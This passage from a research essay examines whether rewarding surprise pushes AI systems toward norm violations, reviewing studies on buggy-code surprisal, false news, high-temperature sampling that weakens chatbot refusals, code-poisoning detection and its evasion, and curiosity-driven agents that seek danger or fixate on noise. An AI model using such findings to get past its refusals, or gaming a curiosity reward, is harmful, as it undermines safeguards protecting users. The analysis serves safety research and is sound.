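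An open-ended system also doesn't have to try everything. Hughes and colleagues note that novelty and learnability don't guarantee coverage. Other researchers have found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and are simple enough for amateurs to learn. Unlike a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, an open-ended system could keep inventing forever without reaching a particular violation that was always available to it.

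### From unpredictable to unsafe

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, base a safety argument on this definition. They assume that a larger prediction error corresponds to a lower predicted probability, as it does for the usual measures of error. The novelty condition then implies that, for an observer at any given time, some later artifacts will always be less probable, and so more surprising, than those already seen. If the artifacts are scientific discoveries, most might be benign but one might enable a dangerous biological agent, and nobody could predict when it would appear.

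They then define a failure of certification. Let $R_t(A)$ be the harm that an observer at time $t$ expects from artifact $A$, and let $\epsilon$ be the most that is acceptable. Certification fails if

$$R_t(A_j)\le\epsilon<R_t(A_k)\quad\text{for some later times } j<k.$$

An artifact that passes inspection now may not be representative of later ones. Both risks in this formula are based on the observer's knowledge at time $t$, so read literally, it describes an observer who can already see that the later artifact is too risky. But the accompanying argument is about risks the observer can't foresee, which is arguably the worse case.

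More importantly, the formula defines a failure without showing that one will occur. If 1% of a system's artifacts are harmful at every level of surprisal, the system can grow more surprising indefinitely and the share of harmful artifacts will stay at 1%. Drift requires the further premise that less predictable artifacts are more often harmful, which amounts to a positive surprisal gap. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge something close to this when they write that failure of alignment is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone", because it also requires a notion of human values.

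One version of the missing premise, that safety testing itself creates the gap, seems plausible. Suppose a system's familiar and unfamiliar outputs are equally numerous, and 1% of each group is harmful at first. Developers test mostly familiar outputs and replace nine-tenths of the harmful ones in that group with harmless ones. Now 0.1% of familiar outputs are harmful and 1% of unfamiliar ones still are, so enrichment among the unfamiliar outputs is about 1.8. A surprise objective would then lead the system away from the outputs that developers had cleaned up. Whether real testing is this lopsided is an empirical question.

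Two other recent arguments also depend on added premises:

- *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) starts from the fact that no evaluation can cover every combination of tools and agents, and concludes that unsafe behaviour is an irreducible risk. The step from untested to unsafe needs a premise about how much of the untested territory is dangerous. The survey's "capability ratchet", in which a dangerous capability stays in the lineage once acquired, would make rare accidents accumulate. But useful capabilities stay for the same reason.
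- Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that groups of agents trained only on their own outputs tend to lose their safety. A safe behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 outputs, and training on that sample then does nothing to maintain it. This mechanism removes rare outputs, so a surprise objective might even slow it down. Their measure of safety also worsens if a model collapses into repeating a single harmless sentence.

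A proof about a stronger form of unpredictability has the same limitation. In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) define strong open-endedness as complexity that keeps growing without large drops. They prove that a computable system with strong open-endedness must be undecidable, so no general method can answer some questions about its future, even given its exact rules and starting state. This rules out one way of checking such a system in advance, but doesn't show how often that check would have found a problem.

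### Whose objective, and is it worth it?

Even if the missing premise is true of some system, a designer could try to choose incentives that lead to good kinds of novelty. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) explain why this is hard. They distinguish the ideal objective, which is what the designer hopes for, including safety, from the explicit incentive, which is what the search selects for, and from the incentives of any learning agents the search produces. In ordinary optimization, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the ideal objective, but in open-ended search it is more like a guess about which pressures will lead to something good. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy.

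Ecoffet and colleagues use biological evolution as their case study, treating it as if its ideal objective had been beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive was survival and reproduction, and humans acquired incentives such as hunger and sexual desire, which once served that goal well. In rich countries more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation, and contraception separates sex from reproduction. The researchers argue that most of what people value, including art, justice and love, exists because humans stopped serving evolution's incentive so strictly. Safety researchers usually treat this kind of divergence as a failure, but a gap between incentives shows only that a system may depart from its design, not that the result will be worse.

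Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) describes how violence and deception may spread among agents that evolve in a simulated world of fierce competition, because these behaviors help the agents survive there. The competition is the cause, so a search for novelty without it might not have the same effect.

People who favour open-ended search mostly accept that it is risky. *OMNI* (2023) recommends pursuing its benefits with safeguards such as human or AI feedback on what counts as interesting. Hughes and colleagues go further and argue that superhuman AI will need open-endedness. They think a system is unlikely to get it from a dataset collected in advance, because continual discovery requires adapting to what the system has already produced. They add that the main safety problems are also practical ones. A system that people can't steer may produce obscure theorems or useless proteins, and one that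 people can't understand stops being open-ended for them. This gives developers a practical reason to work on control, but it covers only some of the danger. A system that designed increasingly effective poisons could be easy to steer and understand. Learnability also offers limited protection against irreversible harm, since it means only that surprises will make sense afterwards.

The evidence from natural and human experiments is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, while an attempt to raise honey production led to "killer bees". Ecoffet and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive and propose a simple benchmark in which novelty search must discover as many behaviours as possible without trying any that crash into a wall. Comparing the result with an unrestricted search would show how much of the novelty depended on the crashes.

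## Whether violations are less predictable in code, news and human judgement

A surprise bonus initially raises the share of violations only if violations have above-average surprisal. Researchers have measured whether they do, or something close to it, in material that people produced without a surprise objective. Software bugs are the best-studied case. They are plentiful, and programmers' records show which lines were wrong, but most bugs break a task's rules without hurting anyone, so they are weak evidence about cruelty or danger.

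### Buggy lines have slightly higher surprisal

Programmers often repeat themselves, which makes code easy to predict. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015) asked in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* whether lines to which a language model assigns low probability are more likely to be wrong. They collected 8,296 bug-fix commits (saved sets of changes) from ten open-source Java projects by searching programmers' notes for words such as "bug" and "fix". They counted lines that a fix deleted as buggy and lines it added as fixed, then compared the 88,058 buggy lines with about 58 million unchanged ones.

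They scored each line by what they call its entropy, which is the average surprisal of its tokens:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 P(t_i \mid h_i).$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the line, $t_i$ is the $i$th token and $h_i$ is the code around that token. The probabilities came from an n-gram model, which counts how often each token appears next to each short run of tokens. Ray and colleagues trained it on the project's other files and added a second set of counts from the file being tested, because programmers reuse names within a file.

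The published version of the study, *On the “Naturalness” of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2016), covers 7,139 fixes from a single busy year in each project. Buggy lines averaged 6.21 bits per token and other lines 5.34. The difference has a Cohen's d (the gap divided by the standard deviation) of 0.26, which is conventionally small. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, a random buggy line would score higher than a random correct line about 57% of the time. The gap was larger for small fixes:

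| Lines the fix deleted | Share of bug fixes | Buggy lines minus other lines | Buggy lines minus fixed lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 2.0 bits | 1.6 bits |
| Up to 7 | 44% | 1.2 bits | 1.0 bits |
| Up to 20 | 60% | 0.8 bits | 0.65 bits |
| Up to 100 | 81% | 0.6 bits | 0.4 bits |
| Any number | 100% | 0.9 bits | 0.7 bits |

Ray and colleagues suggest that programmers who fix a bug often tidy nearby code in the same commit, so large fixes include many lines that were never wrong. That would explain most of the table, but not its last row. For the overall gap to be 0.9 bits, fixes that deleted more than 100 lines must have had a larger gap than medium-sized fixes, even though they should contain the most tidying.

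In one typical case, a programmer on the Netty networking project called a method named `setSuccess` where the rest of the file used `trySuccess`. The line scored 5.96 bits before the fix and 1.34 after it. But a harmless line that created a new logging object scored 9.89 bits because the project had no earlier line like it. The model also missed a bug in a line copied from elsewhere, an error message that printed the maximum chunk size instead of the maximum header size. That line scored only 2.70 bits, and correcting it raised the score to 8.45.

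Bugs that programmers fixed within nine months had much higher surprisal than longer-lived ones, with a Cohen's d of 0.62 or more. Odd-looking bugs may be easier to spot, or they may cause failures sooner. Either way, bugs that nobody has found yet probably look more ordinary than those in the data, so the true gap in surprisal between buggy code and other code may be smaller than the measured one. The same bias could affect any count of violations that includes only those someone noticed.

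### Surprisal is a poor way to find bugs

In the 2015 version, Ray and colleagues also simulated a programmer who inspects lines in order of surprisal. With time to read 5% of the code, this programmer did only 17% better than one who picked lines at random, an enrichment of roughly 1.2. With time to read 20%, the programmer did nearly twice as well as chance.

Enrichment was weaker at the extreme because the very highest scores often went to declarations, which introduce new names and are seldom wrong. Gibberish filled the top of the ranking in the same way in the story example. Scores improved when Ray and colleagues compared each line only with lines of the same grammatical type and gave extra weight to types that had often been buggy before. This version did more than twice as well as chance at 5%.

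It also performed about as well as PMD and FindBugs, two widely used programs that search code for known patterns of error. Sorting their warnings by surprisal within each priority level worked better than using the warnings alone. The improved score relies partly on the history of past bugs, so surprisal alone doesn't account for the results.

Larger models have not made surprisal a reliable bug detector. In *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair*, Yang, Kolak and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with three neural models of code on 395 documented Java bugs. Ranking the lines of a file by surprisal put the faulty line first for 38 bugs with InCoder, 9 with StarCoder and 5 with Code Llama. A standard method based on which lines run during failing tests put it first for 24. These success rates are low, but they still imply that the most surprising line is considerably more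 likely to be faulty than a random one. In a file of 500 lines, a random guess would be right 0.2% of the time, while Code Llama, the weakest of the three models, was right 1.3% of the time.

*An Empirical Study on the Relationship between Defects and Source Code's Unnaturalness* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that finding buggy lines by surprisal alone has a precision below 1%, meaning that more than 99 of every 100 flagged lines are not buggy. This too is compatible with enrichment, because bugs are rare. In Ray and colleagues' 2015 data, about 1 line in 660 was buggy, so even fivefold enrichment would give a precision of only 0.8%.

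### Strange mistakes or strange places

Jiang and colleagues' more important finding is that corrected lines were, on average, just as unpredictable as the buggy ones, although buggy lines were still less predictable than bug-free ones. Ray and colleagues thought that tidying unrelated to the bug had diluted the drop in surprisal after a fix. Jiang and colleagues used collections of bugs that exclude such changes, which should have made the drop clearer if that explanation were right, but the drop disappeared. Only fixes to bugs involving checks lowered surprisal significantly. Inserting errors with standard tools did not raise it significantly.

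A plausible explanation is that bugs cluster in unusual code. A programmer doing something new to the project writes improbable lines and makes more mistakes, and the correct version would be as unprecedented as the wrong one. Lanchantin and Gao (2018), in *Exploring the Naturalness of Buggy Code with Recurrent Neural Networks*, offer slight support for this. They measured how uncertain a neural network was before it saw each character. Average uncertainty was 1.65 on buggy lines and 1.59 on others, so buggy lines occurred in places that were slightly harder to predict.

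The reason surprising code has more bugs matters because a surprise objective usually chooses between outputs for the same prompt. If unusual tasks cause both the surprisal and the bugs, a system choosing among ten ways to write one function gains no surprisal by picking a buggy one, even if bugs are much more common in surprising code across the whole corpus.

Another experiment by Yang and colleagues comes closer to the comparison an optimizer would make. They took 1,290 repairs that automatic tools had proposed for 197 bugs. All the repairs passed the programs' tests, but only one per bug was correct. They ranked the repairs for each bug by how much each one lowered the surprisal of the surrounding code. This method ranked the correct repair first for 127 bugs, while a specialized ranking tool did so for 85. In all six projects, the median correct repair lowered surprisal and the median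 incorrect one raised it.

A system rewarded for surprising repairs would therefore tend to pick wrong ones from this set. I hesitate to extend that to mistakes in general, because automatic tools can fail in clumsy ways that programmers do not, and models trained on public code may have already seen the corrected versions of these well-known projects, which would make the right answers look more probable. Still, the result fits a finding by Sharma and colleagues, described in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), that model-written code tends to be less correct when the model is more uncertain.

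Unlike most bugs, the code poisoning studied in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) is deliberate. An attacker plants altered examples in a code model's training data, which is a violation of the harm kind. The poisoning made the code less predictable, and the researchers used that to detect it. An attacker who knew about the detector could presumably choose more ordinary-looking alterations, so this difference in predictability might shrink once people relied on the detector.

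### False news is more novel

False news breaks a standard of accuracy, which is closest to breaking a task's rules, although some false stories are also dangerous or offensive. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) studied about 126,000 chains of retweets on Twitter, each spreading a story that fact-checking organizations had investigated. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, and the researchers suspected that novelty was partly why.

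To test this, they sampled about 5,000 users who had spread these stories and collected tweets that the users could have seen in the previous 60 days. They used a topic model to represent the tweets and stories as mixtures of 200 topics, then measured how far each story's mixture was from that of the earlier tweets. False stories were farther away on all three distance measures they tried.

True and false stories differed greatly in novelty. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the greatest vertical distance between two cumulative curves, was between 0.4 and 0.5 on each measure. At some level of novelty, then, the share of true stories below it was more than 40 percentage points higher than the share of false stories. Replies to false stories also contained more words expressing surprise and disgust, so users seem to have noticed something unusual about the stories.

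However, novelty measured as distance between topics doesn't show whether anyone would have predicted the claim. A true report about an obscure subject could score high, and a false report that a familiar politician said something typical could score low.

The sample is also selective in two ways. Fact-checkers investigate stories that somebody doubts, so the sample includes few dull stories, whether true or false, such as a local news report with a wrong date. People had also already chosen to share every story in the data. If users share true stories because they are useful but false ones mainly because they are startling, false stories that spread will be more novel than false stories in general. In that case, sharing works like an informal surprise objective, and the novelty the study measures partly reflects that selection as well as the original mix of stories.

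Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the same retweet chains in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*. Although false stories produced larger chains, the reported differences in shape largely vanished when true and false chains of equal size were compared. This changes the account of how false news spreads, but it neither confirms nor undermines the novelty measurement, which was based on what the stories were about.

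### Immoral acts seem less possible

People's expectations seem to exclude immoral acts to some extent. In *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) gave participants short stories about someone with a problem and asked whether various events were possible. The events were immoral, irrational, improbable or contrary to the laws of nature. Participants who had to answer within about a second and a half were more likely to call the immoral acts impossible than those who had time to think.

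Someone stranded without money can steal a train ticket, and most people will agree once they consider it. Phillips and Cushman conclude that theft is often missing from the options that come to mind by default. But people in a hurry may call theft "impossible" simply because they mean it is "out of the question". A similar explanation could apply to the finding that people's idea of a normal amount lies between the average and the ideal.

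On either reading, the studies provide no evidence about how often immoral acts happen. But if human raters score surprise and treat immoral options as more remote than equally rare acceptable ones, a system trained on their scores would get extra reward for violations, even if violations had no higher surprisal under a language model.

### Original ideas and harmful ones

Cropley, Kaufman and Cropley (2008) introduced the term "malevolent creativity" for creativity intended to harm people. Researchers often study it by asking participants for ways to take revenge, or by describing an infuriating situation and counting the nasty solutions. These experiments can show which people produce original harmful ideas, but the share of harmful ideas depends heavily on the instructions. Participants asked for ways to take revenge will suggest some whether or not harmful ideas are more original than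 kind ones.

In *The Dark Side of Creativity*, Gino and Ariely (2012) report that people who scored higher on measures of creativity cheated more for money, as did people whom they had prompted to think creatively. The proposed explanation is that creative people are better at inventing excuses. But a person's cheating tells us little about whether their most original ideas are the harmful ones. The wider literature also calls for caution, because in 2023 a journal retracted *Evil Genius?*, by Gino and Wiltermuth, over discrepancies in its data. That paper reported the reverse effect, that cheating makes people more creative.

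A simpler study could measure whether harm is more common among original ideas. Researchers could ask people for uses of a brick, a standard test of creativity, and have separate judges rate each answer for originality and for harm. The more original answers might well be less harmful, because using a brick as a weapon is one of the first things people think of. Rewarding unusual answers would then probably make violence less common. A harmless-sounding object, such as a paper lantern, might give the opposite result.

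### High surprisal has many causes

Researchers can use language models to measure surprisal directly, on sentences that differ in only a few words. For *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 openings, each with several endings that ranged from expected to ungrammatical. They asked 50 people to rate the likelihood of most of the events described from 0 to 100, and calculated the surprisal of the endings under five neural language models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters.

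| Kind of ending | "Baking a cake inside…" | Average human rating, all items |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | an oven | 92.2 |
| Improbable | an airfryer | 45.6 |
| Impossible | a freezer | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | a sigh | 4.2 |
| Ungrammatical | grasp | not rated |

Average surprisal rose from each row to the next in all five models. But people rated impossible and inconceivable events as equally unlikely, even though a separate group had little trouble sorting them into different categories. A model that counts word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text failed to separate the first four kinds of event, so which words appear together does not alone explain the five models' ordering.

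None of these endings is immoral. Stealing a neighbour's oven to bake the cake would be possible but forbidden, so I guess it would fall near the improbable endings and well below the sigh. If so, the share of violations would rise and then fall as the reward for surprise grew, as in the earlier calculation.

The ordering is less stable than Hu and colleagues' results suggest. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on sentences such as one about a man craving a glass of cold water. They replaced "cold water" with "cold beer", "water cold", "cold tears" or "cold laptops". They expected ungrammatical sentences, like the one with "water cold", to stand out if surprisal tracks grammar. But grammatical sentences that made no sense, like the one with "cold laptops",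 had higher surprisal in every model. Sentences that were merely odd, like the one with "cold tears", had about the same surprisal as the ungrammatical ones in seven models and higher surprisal in the eighth.

The two studies disagree about whether bad grammar or impossible meaning has the higher surprisal, probably because they broke the grammar in different ways. Hu and colleagues used the wrong kind of word, while Leivada and colleagues swapped two words that belonged in the sentence. Hu and colleagues also averaged surprisal over the tokens of the ending, while Leivada and colleagues summed it over the whole sentence. In both studies, though, surprisal rises for several unrelated reasons, so, as Leivada and colleagues point out, a high value doesn't show which one caused it.

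The same ambiguity affects people's reactions to text. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) finds that code with high average surprisal is not necessarily hard for people to understand, and that surprisal scores are difficult to compare between models. A high score for an immoral sentence could therefore be due to the immorality, an unusual word or an awkward phrase, and a different model might score the sentence differently.

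Separating these causes requires matched sentences. *Moral Stories* (Emelin and colleagues, 2021) contains about 12,000 short stories in which a person with a given aim and situation either acts acceptably or breaks a stated social norm. Comparing the surprisal of the two actions would hold the situation fixed, a control the bug studies mostly lack. But the acceptable actions are probably also the conventional ones, so violations could have higher surprisal only because models assign more probability to conventional actions. Adding a third ending with an eccentric but harmless action, such as paying for the train ticket by singing to the conductor, would show whether breaking the norm adds any surprisal beyond being unusual.

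## Experiments that make language models sample less likely words

Changing how the software picks each token can make a language model's output more surprising without retraining the model. The main setting is temperature, which acts roughly like a penalty on surprise when set below 1 and a reward for it when set above 1. Researchers can give the same model the same prompts at several settings and count how often its output breaks a norm.

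Two other settings exclude the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling allows only the k most likely tokens at each step. Top-p sampling allows the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p, so a p of 0.9 discards the least likely tokens, which together hold roughly 10% of the probability. Raising k or p lets in more unlikely tokens. Greedy sampling always takes the most likely token, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) notes that at high temperatures the probabilities can become so even that top-p lets in very unlikely tokens and the text loses coherence.

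These experiments can show drift toward norm-violating outputs as the weight on surprise grows, but not what happens when a system keeps optimizing for surprise, because the model doesn't learn during them.

### Toxic words in the tail

In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) tested two early models without refusal training, GPT-2 Large and CTRL. They gave the models 5,000 ordinary story prompts, such as "Write a happy story about a dog", and the 5,000 most toxic openings from a collection designed to provoke toxic text. An automated classifier scored each continuation from 0 to 1 for toxicity, a norm violation that causes offence.

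On the story prompts, toxicity rose only once p passed about 0.9 for GPT-2 and 0.8 for CTRL. Xu and colleagues infer that toxic tokens are mostly in the least likely 10% of GPT-2's distribution and the least likely 20% of CTRL's. Higher temperatures also raised toxicity, although they tried none above 1. They report the same trend for larger values of k, but the rise must begin at a fairly high k, because GPT-2's mean toxicity score was 0.216 at a k of 10 and 0.209 at a k of 40.

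The trend reversed on the toxic prompts. More abuse is a likely continuation of an abusive opening, so allowing less likely tokens makes abuse less frequent. GPT-2's mean toxicity score fell from 0.492 at a k of 10 to 0.470 at a k of 40. Beam search, which looks for a continuation with high overall probability, made toxicity much worse on these prompts, and wider searches made it worse still. The same two models gave opposite results depending on whether offence was rare or common in the base distribution, as the surprisal gap predicts.

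Xu and colleagues also scored 5,000 samples of GPT-2's training text and found a mean toxicity of 0.133, well below the model's own scores on story prompts. They argue that GPT-2's distribution is flatter than the word frequencies in its training text, which makes it more likely to select toxic tokens from the tail. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 scored 0.216 even when it could choose only among its ten most likely tokens, which excludes most of the tail. Genre may also contribute, since the training text comes from web pages and the model was writing stories, where characters often threaten and insult each other.

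### Models trained to refuse

Developers now train most chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, so recent experiments mostly test whether sampling less likely words weakens those refusals. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) found little sign that it does. The researchers gave models 440 unsafe requests at a temperature of 0.7, then retested six of the models with greedy sampling, which always picks the most likely word (equivalent to a temperature of 0). The switch changed the share of requests that a model fulfilled by between −3 and +5 percentage points, and four of the six models fulfilled slightly more. But both temperatures are below 1, so the test only compares a strong penalty on surprise with a milder one.

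Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models on 876 harmful prompts at temperatures up to 1, with five random seeds at each temperature. On average, the judge's verdict (refusal, partial help or full compliance) varied between seeds for 7.8% of prompts at a temperature of 0 and 19.4% at 1. Yet the rate of full compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1 (3.0%). Larsen suggests that some of the less predictable answers may have been too incoherent to be helpful. Another possibility is that some answers moved from full compliance to partial help, which Larsen counted separately.

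Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *SafeChain* that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, became less safe as the sampling temperature rose. For one model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, the Safe@K safety score fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing top-p or top-k had no significant effect.

Safe@K is the share of prompts for which all K answers are safe, and K was 5. More varied answers would lower this score even if the average answer were no more dangerous. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are safe. Under greedy sampling, the five answers to a prompt are identical, so 90% of prompts pass. If each answer had an independent 90% chance of being safe, only 59% of prompts (0.9⁵) would pass.

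The effect is large in practice. At its default settings, the same R1 model gave safe answers 35.3% of the time on one set of prompts, but gave five safe answers in a row to only 15% of those prompts. Jiang and colleagues also plotted the average share of safe answers and describe safety as degrading overall, but the drop they quote is in the stricter five-answer score. That drop is therefore weak evidence that a typical answer became more harmful.

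### Counting gibberish separately

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) ran the best test so far in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, because they sampled at high temperatures and counted incoherent answers separately. They gave seven models 2,650 prompts, half of them harmful, and drew ten answers to each prompt at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. Three language models voted on whether each answer was a refusal, and a separate detector flagged gibberish.

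In a pilot by Howard and colleagues, the detector flagged 99.97% of Llama 3.1's answers as gibberish at a temperature of 2 and the model's usual top-p of 0.9. The researchers therefore gave Llama a stricter cutoff; the other six models already had one. These cutoffs work much like the coherence filter in the earlier calculation, which predicts that violations will keep rising as a share of the remaining answers.

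They did rise, modestly. Of the prompts that a model refused under greedy sampling, it still gave a coherent refusal to 91.9% at a temperature of 2, averaged over the models. The most detailed breakdown is for Qwen2.5, on harmful prompts that it refused under greedy sampling:

| Answer | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a standard opening | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
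| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 32.2% | 45.2% |
| Coherent, but not a refusal | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Gibberish or unclear | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 made coherent answers that didn't refuse about 1.4 times as common. The larger change was in how the model refused. Under greedy sampling, 87 of its 91 refusals on one set of harmful prompts began "I'm sorry, but I". At a temperature of 2, 43% of samples differed from the greedy opening within the first four tokens, but most of those were still refusals. Much of the extra surprise therefore came from rewording refusals, which doesn't violate any norms.

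The table also exaggerates the net effect because it includes only prompts that the model refused under greedy sampling, so random variation could only turn refusals into answers. Of the full set of 1,300 harmful prompts, Qwen2.5 refused 1,019 under greedy sampling and failed to refuse 281. At a temperature of 2, it gave coherent answers to about 63 of the 1,019 in an average run, but it also refused about 40 of the 281. The share of harmful prompts that received coherent answers therefore rose from about 22% to at most 23%.

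On the same 1,300 prompts, all seven models refused less often. Refusal rates fell by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points for five of them, including Qwen2.5, by about 6 for Gemma-4-E4B, and by nearly 9 for Qwen3.8. Part of the drop came from gibberish, which Howard and colleagues count as a failure to refuse. On the largest set of prompts, Qwen3.8's refusal rate fell by 9.6 points and at most 7.2% of its answers were gibberish, so coherent answers account for at least 2.4 points of the drop.

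When a model's greedy answer was harmless and not a refusal, only 0.7% to 1.4% of its answers at a temperature of 2 were harmful. These figures overstate the net change in harm because they leave out prompts where sampling replaced a harmful greedy answer with a harmless one.

### What decides the direction

The prompt matters because it determines which response is likely. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1, the model's decisions to comply or refuse were unstable for 89% of requests involving copyrighted text, and it complied with such requests nearly half the time. Its decisions were stable for all 15 requests about self-harm, which it seems to have learned to handle in one way. When the likely response is a mistake, sampling less likely words can correct it. Gemma-4-E4B, one of the models Howard and colleagues tested, often refused harmless questions that sounded dangerous. It answered 71%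 of one set of these questions under greedy sampling and 76.6% at a temperature of 2.

Training also makes some outputs improbable, such as compliance with harmful requests in a model taught to refuse them, or insults in a model taught to be polite. *Intent Factored Generation* (Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea, using a method that makes a model's ideas less predictable while keeping its sentences coherent. The model first writes a few keywords for its reply, usually at a high temperature, and then writes the reply at a lower one.

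Ahmed and colleagues applied the method to a model trained on people's preferences for helpful and harmless replies, and compared it with the same model given ordinary preference training. The method made replies significantly less incoherent, but they scored significantly worse on five measures of toxicity. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that exploring more widely exposes more of the undesirable replies to which the model assigns low probability. The increases in toxicity were small in a separate experiment with a model trained on Reddit comments about the news, which already included toxic remarks.

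We would expect that contrast if preference training had widened the surprisal gap for offensive replies. But the two models differed in other ways, and the method changes the training data as well as the sampling, so the extra toxicity may not all come from surprise.

Finally, the direction of the effect can depend on how it is scored. Of the prompts that Llama 3.1 refused under greedy decoding, it still refused about 99% in a single sample at a temperature of 1 and 92% at a temperature of 2. The share of these prompts for which at least one of ten samples was a coherent non-refusal rose from 3% to 16%. The single-sample rate reflects the risk when someone asks once, while the ten-sample rate is closer to the risk for a service that answers the same question many times.

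Whether gibberish counts as a refusal can reverse the result. SORRY-Bench counts any answer that doesn't help with the request as a refusal, including nonsense. The Llama pilot that produced almost nothing but gibberish would have had a nearly perfect safety record by that rule, but by Howard and colleagues' rule it would have counted as refusing almost nothing.

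## Reinforcement learning agents rewarded for curiosity

A reinforcement learning agent with a curiosity bonus keeps learning how to get more surprise, whereas sampling less likely words leaves a language model unchanged. Experiments with these agents can therefore test for drift as optimization continues. Most of these experiments use video games or simulated robots, where the usual violation is harm or danger to the agent itself. Few researchers have counted how often this happens.

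### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced a curiosity bonus that compares the outputs of two neural networks:

1. The target network starts with random weights and never changes. For any game screen $x$ it outputs a list of numbers, $f(x)$, which mean nothing in themselves.
2. The predictor network, $\hat f$, learns to output the same numbers, but it practises only on screens that the agent has visited.
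3. The agent's bonus for reaching a screen is the predictor's squared error there, $\lVert \hat f(x) - f(x)\rVert^2$.
4. The training software adds this bonus to the game's own reward, and the agent learns to collect both.

Neural networks make larger errors on inputs unlike those they trained on, so a curiosity bonus based on prediction error is high on unfamiliar screens. Burda and colleagues tested this by training a predictor on handwritten digits, mostly zeros with varying numbers of another digit mixed in. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as it trained on more examples of that digit. The error works as a rough inverse count of similar experiences. Unlike surprisal under a fixed base distribution, it shrinks as the agent returns to the same screen.

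The main test of the curiosity bonus was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player moves through rooms of deadly obstacles and can go hundreds of steps without scoring. Without the game's own reward, agents consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run found 21. In the best setting, four out of five runs reached a score of 6,700 at some point, while the average human scores 4,753. An agent can't get that far without learning to survive, so the agents learned a good deal of caution from curiosity alone.

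### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues plotted the bonus through one episode and labelled many of its spikes. Four of the labels are for losing a life, eight for narrowly escaping an enemy, three for passing a difficult obstacle and two for picking up an object. Danger accounts for at least 12 of the 17 labels, which suggests that the agent found dangerous moments surprising, though the largest spike came when it first picked up a torch. The plot covers only one episode and doesn't show how many dangerous moments passed without a spike, so we can't use it to calculate how much more common danger was at spikes than in the episode overall.

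In a short section of the paper titled "Dancing with skulls", Burda and colleagues report that once the agents had collected all the game rewards they could reliably get, they often settled into playing with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates and got on and off disappearing bridges. They behaved similarly in Pitfall!, another Atari game. Burda and colleagues suggest that this behaviour "might be related" to dangerous states being hard to reach, and therefore rare in the agent's past experience.

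That explanation seems plausible. An agent can stand on a safe ledge for hundreds of frames, and the predictor trains on all of them. A leap over a skull lasts only a moment, and a failed leap is even shorter, so the predictor would get little training on dangerous moments even if the agent leapt often. The software also divides the bonus by a running estimate of how much bonus returns vary, so small differences in familiarity may still matter after most of the bonus has gone.

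The timing also fits the earlier calculation. When the agent expects no more game reward, only the bonus is left to pursue, which amounts to a higher weight on surprise. But Burda and colleagues report this only as an observation. They don't say how often the agents approached skulls, whether agents without the bonus did so less, or whether the habit grew over training. Jumping over a skull also breaks no rule of the game, and an agent has to survive to keep doing it.

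### The noisy-television problem

Other curious agents end up doing something dull. Burda and colleagues also trained an agent whose bonus was its error in predicting the next screen from the current screen and its action. The game software sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of the new one, a standard way to keep agents from memorizing a fixed sequence of moves. Near the boundary between two rooms, an accidental extra step could put the agent on either side, so it could never learn to predict which room it would see. The agent settled into moving back and forth between the two rooms. Its average score was 400, compared with 8,152 with random network distillation and 2,497 with no bonus.

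An agent rewarded for curiosity can get stuck watching something random, which OpenAI compares to a gambler at a slot machine. This is usually called the noisy-television problem, after a thought experiment about an agent that can't stop watching static. Researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, tested this by putting a television in a simulated maze and letting the agent change the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently given enough time.

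Random network distillation avoids the problem because its prediction target isn't random. The target network always gives the same numbers for the same screen, so the predictor can in principle learn to match them. This is somewhat like the coherence filter in the earlier calculation, where removing nonsense left violations as a larger share of what remained. The agent that could exploit noise stayed in a doorway, while the random network distillation agent went on to interact with skulls. Nobody counted dangerous encounters for either agent, so we don't know whether removing noise caused the danger-seeking.

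Noise can also lead an agent to useful behavior. OpenAI found that a curious agent outplayed agents trained directly on a capped version of the score in a bowling game, probably because the scoreboard flashes unpredictably after a strike.

### Whether death is boring

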